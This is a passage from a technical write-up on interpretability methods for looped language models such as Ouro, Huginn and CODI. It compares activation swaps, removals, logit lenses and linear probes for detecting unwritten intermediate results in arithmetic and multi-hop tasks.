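| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 7% | 10 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 4 of 48 |

Swaps between numbers never worked.

Wang and Reid used the logit lens to track the ranks of the old and new answers at the end of each iteration, to see why single-iteration edits failed. Without an edit, the old answer had a median rank of 1 by the end of iteration 2. In the trials where an edit to iteration 2 alone failed, the edit raised the new answer to a median rank of 7 at the end of that iteration, but the later iterations lowered it to 44 by the end of iteration 4 and returned the old answer to first place.

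Ouro receives the prompt only once, so those later iterations must have rebuilt the old concept from what the edit left in the states, such as traces of the question's other words.

Edits to iteration 4 alone failed for a different reason, since no later iteration could undo them. The model had apparently finished using the intermediate concept by then. The old answer already ranked first when the iteration began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Both problems affect edits to iteration 3 to a lesser degree, which fits their slightly higher score. However, the confidence intervals for the three single-iteration edits overlap.

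This account doesn't fit every category. Swapping countries worked about equally well whichever iterations Wang and Reid edited, so nearly all the benefit of editing three iterations came from months and animals. Overlap between directions may explain part of the difference. The directions for two months have an average cosine similarity of 0.67, so in the simple swap above, about two-thirds of the component removed along the old direction would come back with the new one. But animals also benefited greatly from editing all three iterations, even though their directions overlap about as little as those for countries (0.39 and 0.36).

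Merin found a similar effect of timing in the smaller Ouro model. At the tens digit of a two-digit answer, the edit replaced the part of the state that represented the coming units digit with the corresponding part from another problem. Ouro then wrote the other problem's digit at these rates:

| When Merin made the edit | Other problem's digit written |
|---|---|
| End of iteration 1 | 0.9% |
| End of iteration 2 | 33% |
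| End of iteration 3 | 90% |
| Ends of iterations 1, 2 and 3 | 91% |

Later iterations reversed early edits here too. A single late edit worked much better than it had for Wang and Reid, probably because Merin changed the answer itself rather than a concept the model needed earlier to find it.

Making the edit stronger doesn't solve the timing problem. Doubling its strength in all three iterations cut the success rate from 38% to 7%, perhaps because the stronger edit pushed the states outside the range that later blocks can process. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a component to zero and setting it to its average as different strengths of the same edit, and checks which strengths keep the state within its normal range.

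### Removing one direction or ten

For the removal tests, Wang and Reid used only questions that each model had answered correctly, and counted how many answers survived. They first removed the direction of the concept that the question was about. Then they tried a wider edit. For each layer and token, they took the ten token directions that together best reconstructed the state in an unedited run. Token directions overlap, so subtracting them one at a time would remove some components twice. Wang and Reid therefore converted the ten into perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $Q$, and removed them all at once:

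$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

In Huginn, they edited the one or two iterations before a lens's target, because Huginn's lens directions work only over that distance. The three *windows* they used end at iteration 8, at iteration 12 and at the coda. In the table, "early" means iteration 2 for Ouro and the middle window for Huginn, and "last" means iteration 4 for Ouro and the final window for Huginn.

| Directions removed | Where | Ouro answers kept | Huginn answers kept |
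|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | all | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| The concept | early | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |
| The concept | last | 32 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| An unrelated word | all | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |
| Ten best-fitting | all | 0 of 42 | 1 of 28 |
| Ten best-fitting | early | 6 of 42 | 27 of 28 |
| Ten best-fitting | last | 0 of 42 | 0 of 28 |
| Ten random words | all | 37 of 42 | 26 of 28 |

Removing the single lens direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer, but removing the one for the relevant concept made the answer wrong in more than a quarter of cases for Ouro and more than a third for Huginn. Both models therefore use something that lies along the concept's lens direction.

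Removing one direction from Ouro's state at iteration 2 left all 42 answers intact. A researcher who looked only at that iteration would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the concept there. Wang and Reid argue that the next iteration restored the concept, which fits the old answer's recovery after their swaps. One direction holds only a small part of the state's information about the question, so the rest was enough to rebuild the concept. Removing ten directions left too little information to do this, and only six answers survived.

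The comparison with ten random words doesn't control for how much of the state each edit removes. Wang and Reid chose the ten real directions because they fit the state well, but the state may have only a small component along the directions of random words. The real edit therefore probably removed more of the state than the control did, and some of the damage may come from the amount removed. A better control would remove a random component of equal length, much as Massoli and colleagues matched the size of their random replacements.

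Ordinary transformers can also repair themselves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In Ouro, the blocks that first produced a concept run again in the next iteration, which should make this kind of repair easier.

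Wang and Reid also removed the direction of the answer token. Qwen kept 53% of its correct answers, Ouro 19% and Huginn none. This is weak evidence about hidden steps, because removing an answer's direction close to the output lowers that token's score almost by construction.

### Why only late edits work in Huginn

In Huginn, swaps succeeded in 25 of 192 trials whether the edit covered all three windows or only the last one, and the counts also matched within each category. Swaps in the middle window alone succeeded in only 3% of trials.

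The limited range of Huginn's lenses can't fully explain this, because each edit used the lens aimed at the end of its own window. A more likely cause is the encoded prompt, which enters the core again at every iteration. Wang and Reid tested this by changing the encoded prompt partway through a run, without directly editing the recurrent state.

In one test, they scaled the encoding down from a chosen iteration onwards. With the encoding at three-quarters of its normal strength, Huginn predicted the same next token as before on at least seven of eight prompts. At a quarter or less, it did so on none, even when only the last four of the 16 iterations received the weaker encoding. When they cut off the encoding at iteration 8, the median rank of the answer they were tracking fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and soon reached about 40,000, no better than chance.

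The state alone did not preserve the answer. However, Huginn always ran with a prompt encoding during training, so removing it may have disrupted the core in general and erased a stored answer in the process.

Wang and Reid's replacement test, described earlier, avoids much of this problem because switching to another prompt's encoding still gives the core a normal input. If Huginn had stored the old answer instead of recomputing it from the prompt, some of the 30 runs should have kept it, but none did.

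Switching a run from prompt A to prompt B at iteration 12 is the same computation as running B and replacing every core state at that point with A's. The output is B's answer, so even replacing the whole recurrent state has no lasting effect if enough iterations follow. It is therefore unsurprising that removing ten directions in Huginn's middle window left 27 of 28 answers intact. For the same reason, replacing the whole state at a position that matters can leave Huginn's answer unchanged, unless the researcher does it near the end of the run.

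A loop that settles on a fixed point determined by the prompt should behave this way. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives related evidence from the attention cache. If each earlier token keeps only the cache entries from its last iteration, and later tokens use those at every iteration, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K barely changes, but Ouro's collapses. This suggests that later tokens depend heavily on the earlier tokens' intermediate iterations in Ouro, but only a little in Huginn.

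The replacement test used only three pairs of prompts, each in both directions. The new answer needed about four iterations to approach first place, which is how many remained after the latest switch. A calculation that needed ten iterations couldn't restart and finish in four, so the test doesn't show that Huginn would recompute a long calculation as easily as a fact. Recomputing an answer also doesn't rule out hidden steps, because the model could go through them in the few iterations it needs to reach the answer.

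### Adding a concept the model wasn't using

Wang and Reid also added directions for concepts unrelated to the prompt, then asked the model what it was thinking of. The added concept was Ouro's top prediction 31% of the time. In Huginn, none of 97 added concepts reached the top 100. For "lightning", the strongest edit improved the word's rank from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

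Wang and Reid had more success with Huginn when they swapped a concept that it was already about to name. The replacement reached its top five predictions in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. They suggest that a model can express an added concept only if it was trained with the output head applied at every iteration, as Ouro was.

Other differences could also explain the result. The swaps covered every token, including the one from which the model predicts its answer, whereas the added concepts went only into the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry them to the answer. In Huginn, the prompt encoding could have erased them before they reached the answer. Separating these explanations would require models that differ only in their training loss or only in input injection.

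### When an edit changes nothing

A test should start by checking whether the model can do the task without an edit. In the main swap test, Huginn answered 28 of the 64 unedited questions correctly, compared with 42 for Ouro, so many of its swaps had little chance of success. In a separate test of questions with two linked facts, Huginn got 25 of 90 right before editing, and the swap worked in 5 of 90 trials. When a model often fails without an edit, a low swap success rate is poor evidence that it ignores the concept. A lens could also read the language of a passage from Huginn's states, but Huginn failed all eight questions that asked for the passage's author.

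If the model can do the task but the edit fails, the edit may have come at the wrong iteration. On Ouro, it makes sense to repeat the edit in every remaining iteration, and on Huginn to make it near the end. If it still fails, it may be too narrow. A researcher can test this by widening the edit to several directions and comparing it with a random edit of the same size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, adds that the donor's value may not suit the new context, or that a second circuit may do the same job as the edited one.

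For 2 * 3 + 1, the best test would swap the direction for 6 with the direction for 8, provided the model reliably gets the sum right. If the model uses the intermediate result, the answer should change from 7 to 9. An answer of 8 would suggest that the edit had only pushed the 8 into the output. If the answer stayed at 7, the model might still have computed and used the 6 before the edit, or at another token. For sums, Merin also keeps the edit from altering any digit copied from the question, because changing a copied 2 or 3 could change the answer without involving an intermediate result.

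## Training a linear probe for a chosen value

Every lens described so far ends at the unembedding matrix, so it can show a 6 only if the state, after any mapping, points towards the token "6". A linear probe instead learns its own direction for each value from labelled examples. For a recorded state $s$, it gives each possible value $y$ a probability:

$$p(y \mid s) = \text{softmax}(V s + c)_y$$

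The matrix $V$ has one row per value, so a probe for a digit has ten rows. Training adjusts only $V$ and the offset $c$. A probe works better when the model stores a value linearly but not along the directions of its output words, or when no single word expresses the value.

### Sums that a probe finds before the lens does

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, an ordinary 36-layer transformer, add three ten-digit numbers. They recorded its states as it wrote the sum and tried to identify the current digit with linear probes and with the logit lens.

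| Layers | Linear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | near chance | near chance |
| 24–29 | above 90% | low |
| 30–36 | high | rises to match the probe |

The caption to their plot gives a more conservative figure for the probe, over 80% from about layer 24. Either way, a researcher who used only the lens would conclude that the digit appears about six layers later than it does.

Wen and colleagues take the gap as proof that the digit lies in directions unaligned with the output words. That is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled sums and chooses among ten digits rather than a whole vocabulary.

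Probes also found quantities that the lens cannot express. In column addition, the model needs the carry from the column to the right. If a lens shows "1", it could mean a carry of 1 or the digit 1. At the final layer, Wen and colleagues' probes identified the carry with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the column's own sum, before the carry is added, with 98.6%.

The wrong type of probe can miss a value that the model's states contain. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) compared four types on three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. Linear regression, which outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest digit, did poorly at every layer. Logistic regression, the classifier in the formula above, reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, as did a small neural network and a probe that treats the digit as an angle on a circle. The model's states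 arranged the digits roughly in a circle, so no single direction put them in order from 0 to 9, as linear regression requires.

#### A probe that does the sum itself

Like a tuned lens, a probe can add a 6 and a 1 that the state holds separately, before any block of the model has done so. It can score each candidate answer $y$ as

$$2y(6 + 1) - y^2$$

For any fixed $y$, this is a weighted sum of the two stored numbers plus a constant, which a linear probe can compute. The candidates 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48, so the probe picks 7.

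To check whether the sum probes were adding the operands themselves, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to identify the digits of the two operands at layer 5. These networks were 88% to 100% accurate, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the sum probes had been doing the addition, they should have been accurate at layer 5 too. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because the early states might hold the operands in a form that is easy to identify but hard to add, especially for a probe trained on only 560 sums.

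### Labels, splits and penalties

The label for the intermediate result of 2 * 3 + 1 is 6. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) kept only questions their model answered correctly, as Lu and colleagues did. They trained a separate probe for every combination of position, depth and label, which came to 896 probes for one length of problem. On a looped model, each iteration adds more probes.

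A ten-digit probe has 20,480 weights on the smaller Ouro model and 52,800 on Huginn. With a few hundred questions, that is enough to memorise the labels without finding anything general. *Regularisation* limits this by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

$$\min_{V,\,c}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid s_i) + \lambda \lVert V \rVert^2$$

Merin also first reduces the states to the 256 directions along which the training states vary most. Merin chooses the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, using further splits within the training data, so the test questions don't affect the choice.

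How the researcher splits the questions into training and test data matters as much as the penalty. If the same story about stickers appears in both sets with different numbers, a probe can do well by learning how that story's wording relates to its labels. Merin keeps all questions from one template together, trains on four-fifths of the templates and tests on the rest, and repeats this until every template has been in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same principle to written reasoning. It never tests a probe on a chain of thought used to train it, because states from the same chain are very similar.

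### Baselines and control tasks

The right baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is often higher than one divided by the number of labels. Merin's probe for the last digit of the largest number in a question scored 40.8% at the end of the prompt. Always guessing the most common digit would also have scored 40.8%, whereas guessing digits at random would have scored about 10%.

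*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports several baselines together for a probe meant to predict answers the model couldn't yet give. The model was a small looped transformer that followed chains of relations to one of 40 answers.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% |
| Baseline from answer frequencies | 4.8% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% |
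| Uniform guessing | 2.5% |

The probe's score is more than double that of uniform guessing, but less than one point above the frequency baseline. When Lam-Muir shuffled the answers 1,000 times and repeated the test, only about 1% of the shuffled scores were as high as the real one, so there was probably some signal, though a very weak one.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. A *control task* replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that only the probe itself could learn. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. On a grammatical labelling task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes linear. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study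 of small looped models, uses shuffled labels as the control and counts a value as decodable when selectivity reaches 0.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control tasks are too artificial, since the best model for them purely memorises. Arithmetic raises a more specific problem, because the probe that added 6 and 1 would easily pass a shuffled-label control. It gets real sums right and can't predict shuffled ones. High selectivity rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a probe that calculates the value from copies of the question's numbers.

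### A copied digit that an ordinary probe misses

Such copies can reach the end of the prompt even when an ordinary probe misses them, as it did with the copied digit in Ouro. Merin measured this gap in four models using *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in a single token.

Each of 137 families contained ten versions of one word problem, identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference between their states at the last token must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the family's average state from each version's state, trained the usual probe on the remainder, and tested it on templates not used in training.

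To see why the subtraction helps, suppose one entry in the state equals 100 plus the digit for one question and 37 plus the digit for another. A 4 then appears as 104 or 41, and a probe can't recover the digit for a new question unless it is given the number to subtract. The family averages are 104.5 and 41.5, so after subtraction a 4 is −0.5 in both. In the smaller Ouro model, the variation within a family was only 5% to 7% as large as the variation between questions.

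| Model | Minimal pairs | Ordinary probe, same questions | Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not run |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Guessing would score 0.10. Where the minimal-pair column gives a single number, it is an average over layers or iterations. The 0.52 is from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, and the model's other layers scored at most 0.29. The final doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on GSM8K questions but still helped slightly on questions from the other source of training problems.

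So even a probe trained on tens of thousands of questions can miss a value that is present. But the minimal-pair method can't replace the ordinary probe, because it needs several versions of a question to identify that question's digit. It can therefore test whether information is present, but it can't decode a new prompt.

The gap also depends on how varied the questions are. The ordinary probe identified digits of both operands with 96% to 100% accuracy on bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where the prompts differ only in their numbers. It might work just as well on the short sums that Lu and colleagues gave Huginn. Merin demonstrated the gap for copied digits, but nobody has yet measured it for values that a language model computes.

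#### Why success is ambiguous too

Merin then added an irrelevant sentence to the word problems, such as "a nearby park has 43 red benches", and varied either its number or its colour. Using minimal pairs, Merin identified the number from Ouro's last prompt state with 96% to 100% accuracy and the colour with 99% to 100%. Changing the number altered the first token of Ouro's answer in at most 2.6% of families, so the method wasn't just detecting a change in the answer.

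Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt. If a probe decodes a 6 there for the prompt 2 * 3 + 1, the model may have computed the 6, or the probe may have computed it from traces of the 2 and the 3.

### Separating a computed value from its inputs

Merin's protocol for telling these apart varies the operands together and keeps the rest of the question fixed. It then compares a candidate value, such as $a + b$, with alternative explanations, starting with the most trivial.

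#### The copy ceiling

If a state holds only separate copies of the operands, it has the form $f(a) + g(b)$. A linear probe on such a state can do no better than the same probe trained on the digits themselves, each written as a list of zeros with a single 1. Merin calls the accuracy of the probe on the digits the *copy ceiling*, and scores each candidate by how far its accuracy on the state exceeds its own ceiling.

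The test works on units digits because, unlike an ordinary sum, they wrap around from 9 to 0. The simplest wrapped case is whether the sum of two binary digits is odd. Let $D(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)$ measure how strongly a probe favours "odd". Then

$$D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0)$$

because both sides add up the same four terms. A correct probe would need the left side to be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible. The trick that produced a 7 from copies of 6 and 1 fails here. For Ouro's bare additions, the copy ceiling for the sum's units digit was 0.10, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.71.

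The numbers $a + b$ and $a - b$ differ by $2b$, so they are always both even or both odd. A probe that detected only this parity would score above chance on the units digit of either number. To remove this advantage, Merin switched from the units digit to the remainder after division by 5.

Beating the ceiling shows only that the model has combined the operands somehow. Before Ouro began answering the same kind of bare addition problem, the probe for $a + b$ beat its ceiling by 0.37, but the probe for $a - b$, which isn't needed to solve the problem, beat its ceiling by 0.46.

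#### The operation swap

To test whether the readable combination changes with the question, Merin next wrote pairs of problems that differ only in the first operation. In one version, a friend "gave her" some stickers, so the first step is $a + b$; in the other, a friend "took" them, so it is $a - b$.

Merin removes whatever copies of the operands and the answer can explain from the states. The test then groups the states by the value of $a + b$ and measures what share of the remaining variance the group averages explain, and does the same for $a - b$. $D_+$ is the lead of the sum over the difference on addition problems, and $D_-$ is the lead of the difference over the sum on subtraction problems:

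$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A fixed bias in the state toward differences lowers $D_+$ and raises $D_-$ by the same amount, so it cancels. A value follows the operation if both leads are positive and $I$ is at least 0.30 times $N$, where $N$ is the average share explained by the value the problem needs.

Merin's original version compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed on a case with a known answer. One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result of a small sum, a probe could identify even random functions of the two operands with 99% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy therefore couldn't be used to pick out the right operation, though the shares of variance still could.

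#### Synthetic mixtures

The threshold of 0.30 comes from artificial data. Merin built 420 sets of states that contained copies of the operands and a generic nonlinear mixture of them, such as products of random codes, but no term for the candidate value. The highest ratio of $I$ to $N$ among them was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to get the threshold. None of 420 new sets passed it. Real models may mix numbers in ways that these sets don't cover, so the threshold is a calibrated guess.

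#### The copy-controlled clamp

The clamp tests whether the model uses the value by replacing the part of the state that represents it with the matching part from a partner problem. The controls are a whole-state replacement and a random edit, as described earlier.

The clamp also must not affect copied digits, so Merin first removes any overlap between the copied digits' directions and the candidate's. In one Qwen test, a clamp that kept this overlap changed a written intermediate result in 30% of pairs, compared with only 2% after Merin removed it. Without this control, the 30% would have looked like proof that the model had computed the result in advance.

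### Trying the tests where the answer is known

To check that the protocol can produce a positive result, Merin ran it on values that a model certainly uses. In most of these controls, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sub-answer and then the final answer to a two-step problem.

Applying the clamp one token before the model wrote the sub-answer made it write the partner's sub-answer instead in 61% of pairs, while a random edit never did. Applying the clamp at the written sub-answer, which the model needed four tokens later, changed the final answer as predicted in 81% of pairs. These cases are easy because the value was about to appear in the text or was already there. The clamp also passed the capital-city test described earlier, which is harder because Qwen never writes the country.

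Merin trained five small transformers from scratch on a task with an intermediate result that the model doesn't write out but needs several tokens later. The clamp detected this result in all five models, eight tokens before the answer, and gave no false positives in control models that didn't need it.

The operation swap passed its controls in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but in the small transformers it gave a positive result wherever the intermediate was readable, even at positions where nothing used it. One of 270 new synthetic sets also passed. A positive swap is therefore evidence that a value is present, and only the clamp tests whether the model uses it.

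### The unwritten sum in Ouro

Merin applied the protocol to the smaller Ouro model with problems of this form: Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend, and uses 13. How many are left? The answer is $a + b - c$, so the model never writes the intermediate sum $a + b$. Merin again supplied the answer's tens digit and read the state at that digit.

In two studies of 7,200 problems each, the probe score for $a + b$ was about 0.21 above its copy ceiling after the fourth iteration. The sum was also more readable than $a - b$ in all 24 templates. It wasn't readable at the last prompt token, before the answer began.

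A third study swapped the operation. These are the shares of the remaining variance that each value explained:

| | $a + b$ | $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Addition problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Subtraction problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The leads are 0.002 and 0.007, so $I$ is 0.0045. The needed value explains 0.007 on average, and the ratio from unrounded values is 0.63, well above the threshold, so the trace follows the operation. The trace remained when Merin removed the effects of the carry and borrow, though the sum's lead on addition problems then shrank to 0.001.

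The value that the model was about to write explained less than 1% of the remaining variance here, compared with 11% to 15% in the Qwen and Mistral controls.

Even a clear signal would have two possible explanations. In the sticker problem, the first step gives 60 and the answer is 47. Ouro might compute 60 and subtract 13, or it might reach 47 in some other way and hold a state from which adding 13 back gives 60. Because the first step's sum equals the answer plus $c$ in every problem, no label can distinguish these explanations.

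The order in which values become readable across iterations isn't evidence of a hidden step either. In one study, $a + b$ and the answer were each 0.16 above their ceilings after the first iteration. After the second, the answer was 0.53 above its ceiling and $a + b$ was 0.38 above. Probes can also read combinations from Ouro that the problem doesn't require. The sum $a + c$ reached 0.46 above its ceiling after the second iteration, then fell to 0.09 by the fourth, while $a + b$ peaked at 0.45 after the third and then fell to about half that. A researcher who probed only for $a + c$ after the second iteration might have reported an intermediate step that the problem doesn't contain.

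#### Does Ouro use it?

When Merin replaced the directions for $a + b$ at the end of the third iteration, Ouro wrote the partner's digit in 1.7% of pairs, compared with the 90% reported earlier for the answer's own directions. The state could already have contained an answer that overrode the edit, so a further test held the partner's $a + b$ in place at the ends of iterations 1 to 3. The digit then changed in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random edit.

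Under the rule Merin had fixed in advance, this counted as unused because editing $a - b$ changed the digit at least as often. That comparison later proved weak, because in the small transformers, where the intermediate certainly mattered, editing the directions for the opposite operation changed the answer about as often as editing the right ones. Measured against the random edit alone, the effect in Ouro is above zero but too small to establish whether the model uses the value.

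The faint signal in Ouro may not be why the clamp failed to detect use of the sum. Merin added noise to the data used to locate the intermediate in the small transformers, reducing the signal to about Ouro's level, and the clamp still detected its use in all five. But the noise affected only the search for the right directions, and the models' own representations remained strong. Whether Ouro uses the sum at this position remains unresolved.

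### A readable sub-answer with no effect

Merin also re-tested a claim by Kudo and colleagues that ordinary language models work out sub-answers only while writing a chain of thought. They relied partly on probes that did poorly before the chain began, which is weak evidence given the copied-digit result.

When Qwen2.5-7B answered without a chain, a probe at the last prompt token identified the sub-answer up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Replacing the whole state at that token never changed the answer, so the probe's accuracy is not good evidence of an early hidden step.

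The model could still have carried the sub-answer by another route, so Merin replaced every state between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer position, at every layer, with the states from a paired problem. The paired problems had the same answer but different sub-answers, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the model carried the sub-answer through those positions, replacing the first problem's 4 with the second's 3 should produce 1 + 3 = 4, which answers neither problem. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the operand's own token instead.

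So the model didn't carry the sub-answer forward on its own, which fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. When the paired problems had different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly through the "=" sign, so the model may carry forward a weak signal related to the answer. When the model did write a chain, the protocol couldn't show whether the model held the sub-answer before writing it.

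### CODI, where the probe and the lens agree

CODI trains a model to do extra computation at added positions in the sequence instead of through added depth. Before answering, the model produces a fixed number of *latent tokens*, vectors that it takes back as input without converting them to words. The same network also learns to write out its reasoning, and training pushes the state it reaches with latent tokens towards the state it reaches with written reasoning. Each latent token has its own position, so a researcher can look for successive reasoning steps at separate positions, whereas Huginn and Ouro repeatedly update the state at the same position.

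Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent tokens on sums with a known intermediate value:

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13. The answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16. The logit lens gave the correct $s_2$ an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six latent tokens. Linear probes identified $s_2$ almost perfectly, compared with 2% for guessing.

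The lens probably works here because the network learned to write these same values as tokens. Liang and Pan found support for this on much longer problems. Late intermediate values stayed readable when they removed the training term that matches the silent and written versions, but not when they also removed the training on written steps.

To test whether the model used $s_2$, the researchers copied states between prompts with the same final input but different intermediate values. Copying the state just before the first latent token produced the other prompt's answer in 90% of cases. This fell to 80% at the first latent token, 72% at the second and zero at the sixth, although a probe could identify $s_2$ at all six.

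The late tokens can still support some correct answers. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's attention to all latent tokens except the fifth, the model still got 47% of its previously correct answers right, and 28% with only the sixth. The late tokens seem to hold extra copies of values that matter little while the early copies are available, so editing a value at one position can leave usable copies at others.

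The agreement between probe and lens is also limited, because on problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were usually readable. Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives only five possible results, so most of the information about the earlier value is lost, and the model often doesn't need to track it. With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying by a nonzero number loses no information. The model's accuracy fell sharply in that setting, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. An unreadable intermediate value may therefore mean that the model solved the problem without computing it, or that the model never learned the task.

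Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a CODI model that solves three-step maths problems had similarly orderly storage, with the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that CODI and a related model could often give the same answers on logical reasoning problems without their latent tokens. Liang and Pan's small model did need its latent tokens for two-step sums. Blocking the answer position's access to all six tokens and the markers on either side cut accuracy to 3.8% on problems the model had previously answered correctly.

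## Checking the lenses on small models with known intermediate steps

The rank test on Huginn's sums found no clear period in which 6 had appeared and 7 had not. Either Huginn doesn't work in such steps or the lenses can't read them, and we can't tell which from Huginn because nobody knows how it adds. A better test of the lenses is to train a small looped model on one task whose intermediate results are known, then apply the lenses to it. If an intervention shows that the model relies on a result that a lens misses, the lens is at fault. Merin checked the clamp on small transformers for the same reason.

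Even when the task is known, a trained model may solve it with an unexpected algorithm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, removed this uncertainty in one control. Their model had to report, at every position in a string of binary digits, whether the number of ones so far was odd. They revealed one digit per iteration, so the model couldn't use the tenth digit before the tenth iteration. They then measured how many iterations the decoded answers took to reach their final values and found that each extra digit added exactly one iteration, as expected.

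### Eight hops by hand

Suppose a prompt lists the arrows of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and part of the cycle is

$$3 \to 11 \to 6 \to 2 \to 9 \to 14 \to 0 \to 5 \to 12$$

The question is which node you reach after eight hops from node 3, and the answer is node 12. A model that takes one hop per iteration finds node 11 from node 3, then node 6 from node 11, and so on.

A model could also double the distance at each iteration. In the first, it records where one hop leads from every node. In the second, it replaces each node's record with the record of the node it points to. Node 3 points to 11 and 11 points to 6, so the record for 3 becomes 6, two hops away. The record for 6 likewise becomes 9. The third iteration combines these records to find that four hops from 3 lead to 9, and also finds that four hops from 9 lead to 12. The fourth combines those results to find that eight hops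 from 3 lead to 12.

| Iteration | One hop at a time | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |

The first two readings are identical. After that, 2, 14, 0 and 5 never appear in the doubling model's record for node 3, so a test that requires 2 to appear before 9 would miss a real multi-step calculation. Doubling is a realistic possibility. On a related task, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) found that one extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops an ordinary transformer could learn to follow.

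### One hop per iteration, several, or none

*Inside the Loop* trained looped models on cycles like this one, with questions of 1 to 15 hops. The loss applied only to the final output, so training never supplied the intermediate nodes. Linear probes read the state at the last token before the answer. The study compared three ways of dividing 32 block executions, using only training runs whose models answered at least 95% of eight-hop questions correctly.

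| Blocks and iterations | Hops that the probes found |
|---|---|
| 2 blocks, 16 iterations | about one per iteration in two runs; hops 2 to 7 never readable in the third |
| 4 blocks, 8 iterations | roughly one per iteration in all three runs, with a slow start and a later double hop |
| 8 blocks, 4 iterations | several per iteration in both runs |

A model could use a shortcut on a cycle, because 12 hops forward reach the same node as four hops back. One of the two-block models didn't use it. Probes recovered all 12 nodes of the forward walk with a selectivity of at least 0.92, but selectivity for the nodes on the backward route never exceeded 0.29.

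The logit lens was much less reliable than the probes. In one four-block run, it decoded the hop-4 node after iteration 4 with probability 0.53 and the hop-7 node after iteration 7 with probability 1.00. But it showed intermediate nodes in only one run for each way of dividing the blocks. In the other runs, it decoded only the final answer, even though probes found the intermediate nodes in most of them. A researcher using only the lens would usually have concluded that these models don't work in steps.

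The two-block run with unreadable middle hops still answered 99% of eight-hop questions. Simple doubling at the last token can't explain this result, because hops 2 and 4 would then have been readable. The model may have done the intermediate computation at other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The study tested whether the models used these states by copying in states from a donor question, which had the same cycle but a different starting node. On six-hop questions, copying after the second iteration always produced the donor's answer in two of three four-block runs, while the third run needed a copy after the sixth iteration. The copied states therefore determine the answer, but an early copy might carry only the donor's starting node, which would also lead to the donor's answer.

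A donor from a different cycle can distinguish these possibilities. If the state holds the current node, the model should continue from that node along the arrows of its own prompt. It did so more often than chance in only one of five four-block runs, and at most 19% of the time in that run, compared with 6% for guessing. The state might instead identify a node by where its arrow appears in the shuffled list, which would not carry over to another prompt. The evidence that each decoded node serves as the input to the next hop is therefore weaker than the orderly probe readings suggest.

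### The same steps in different places

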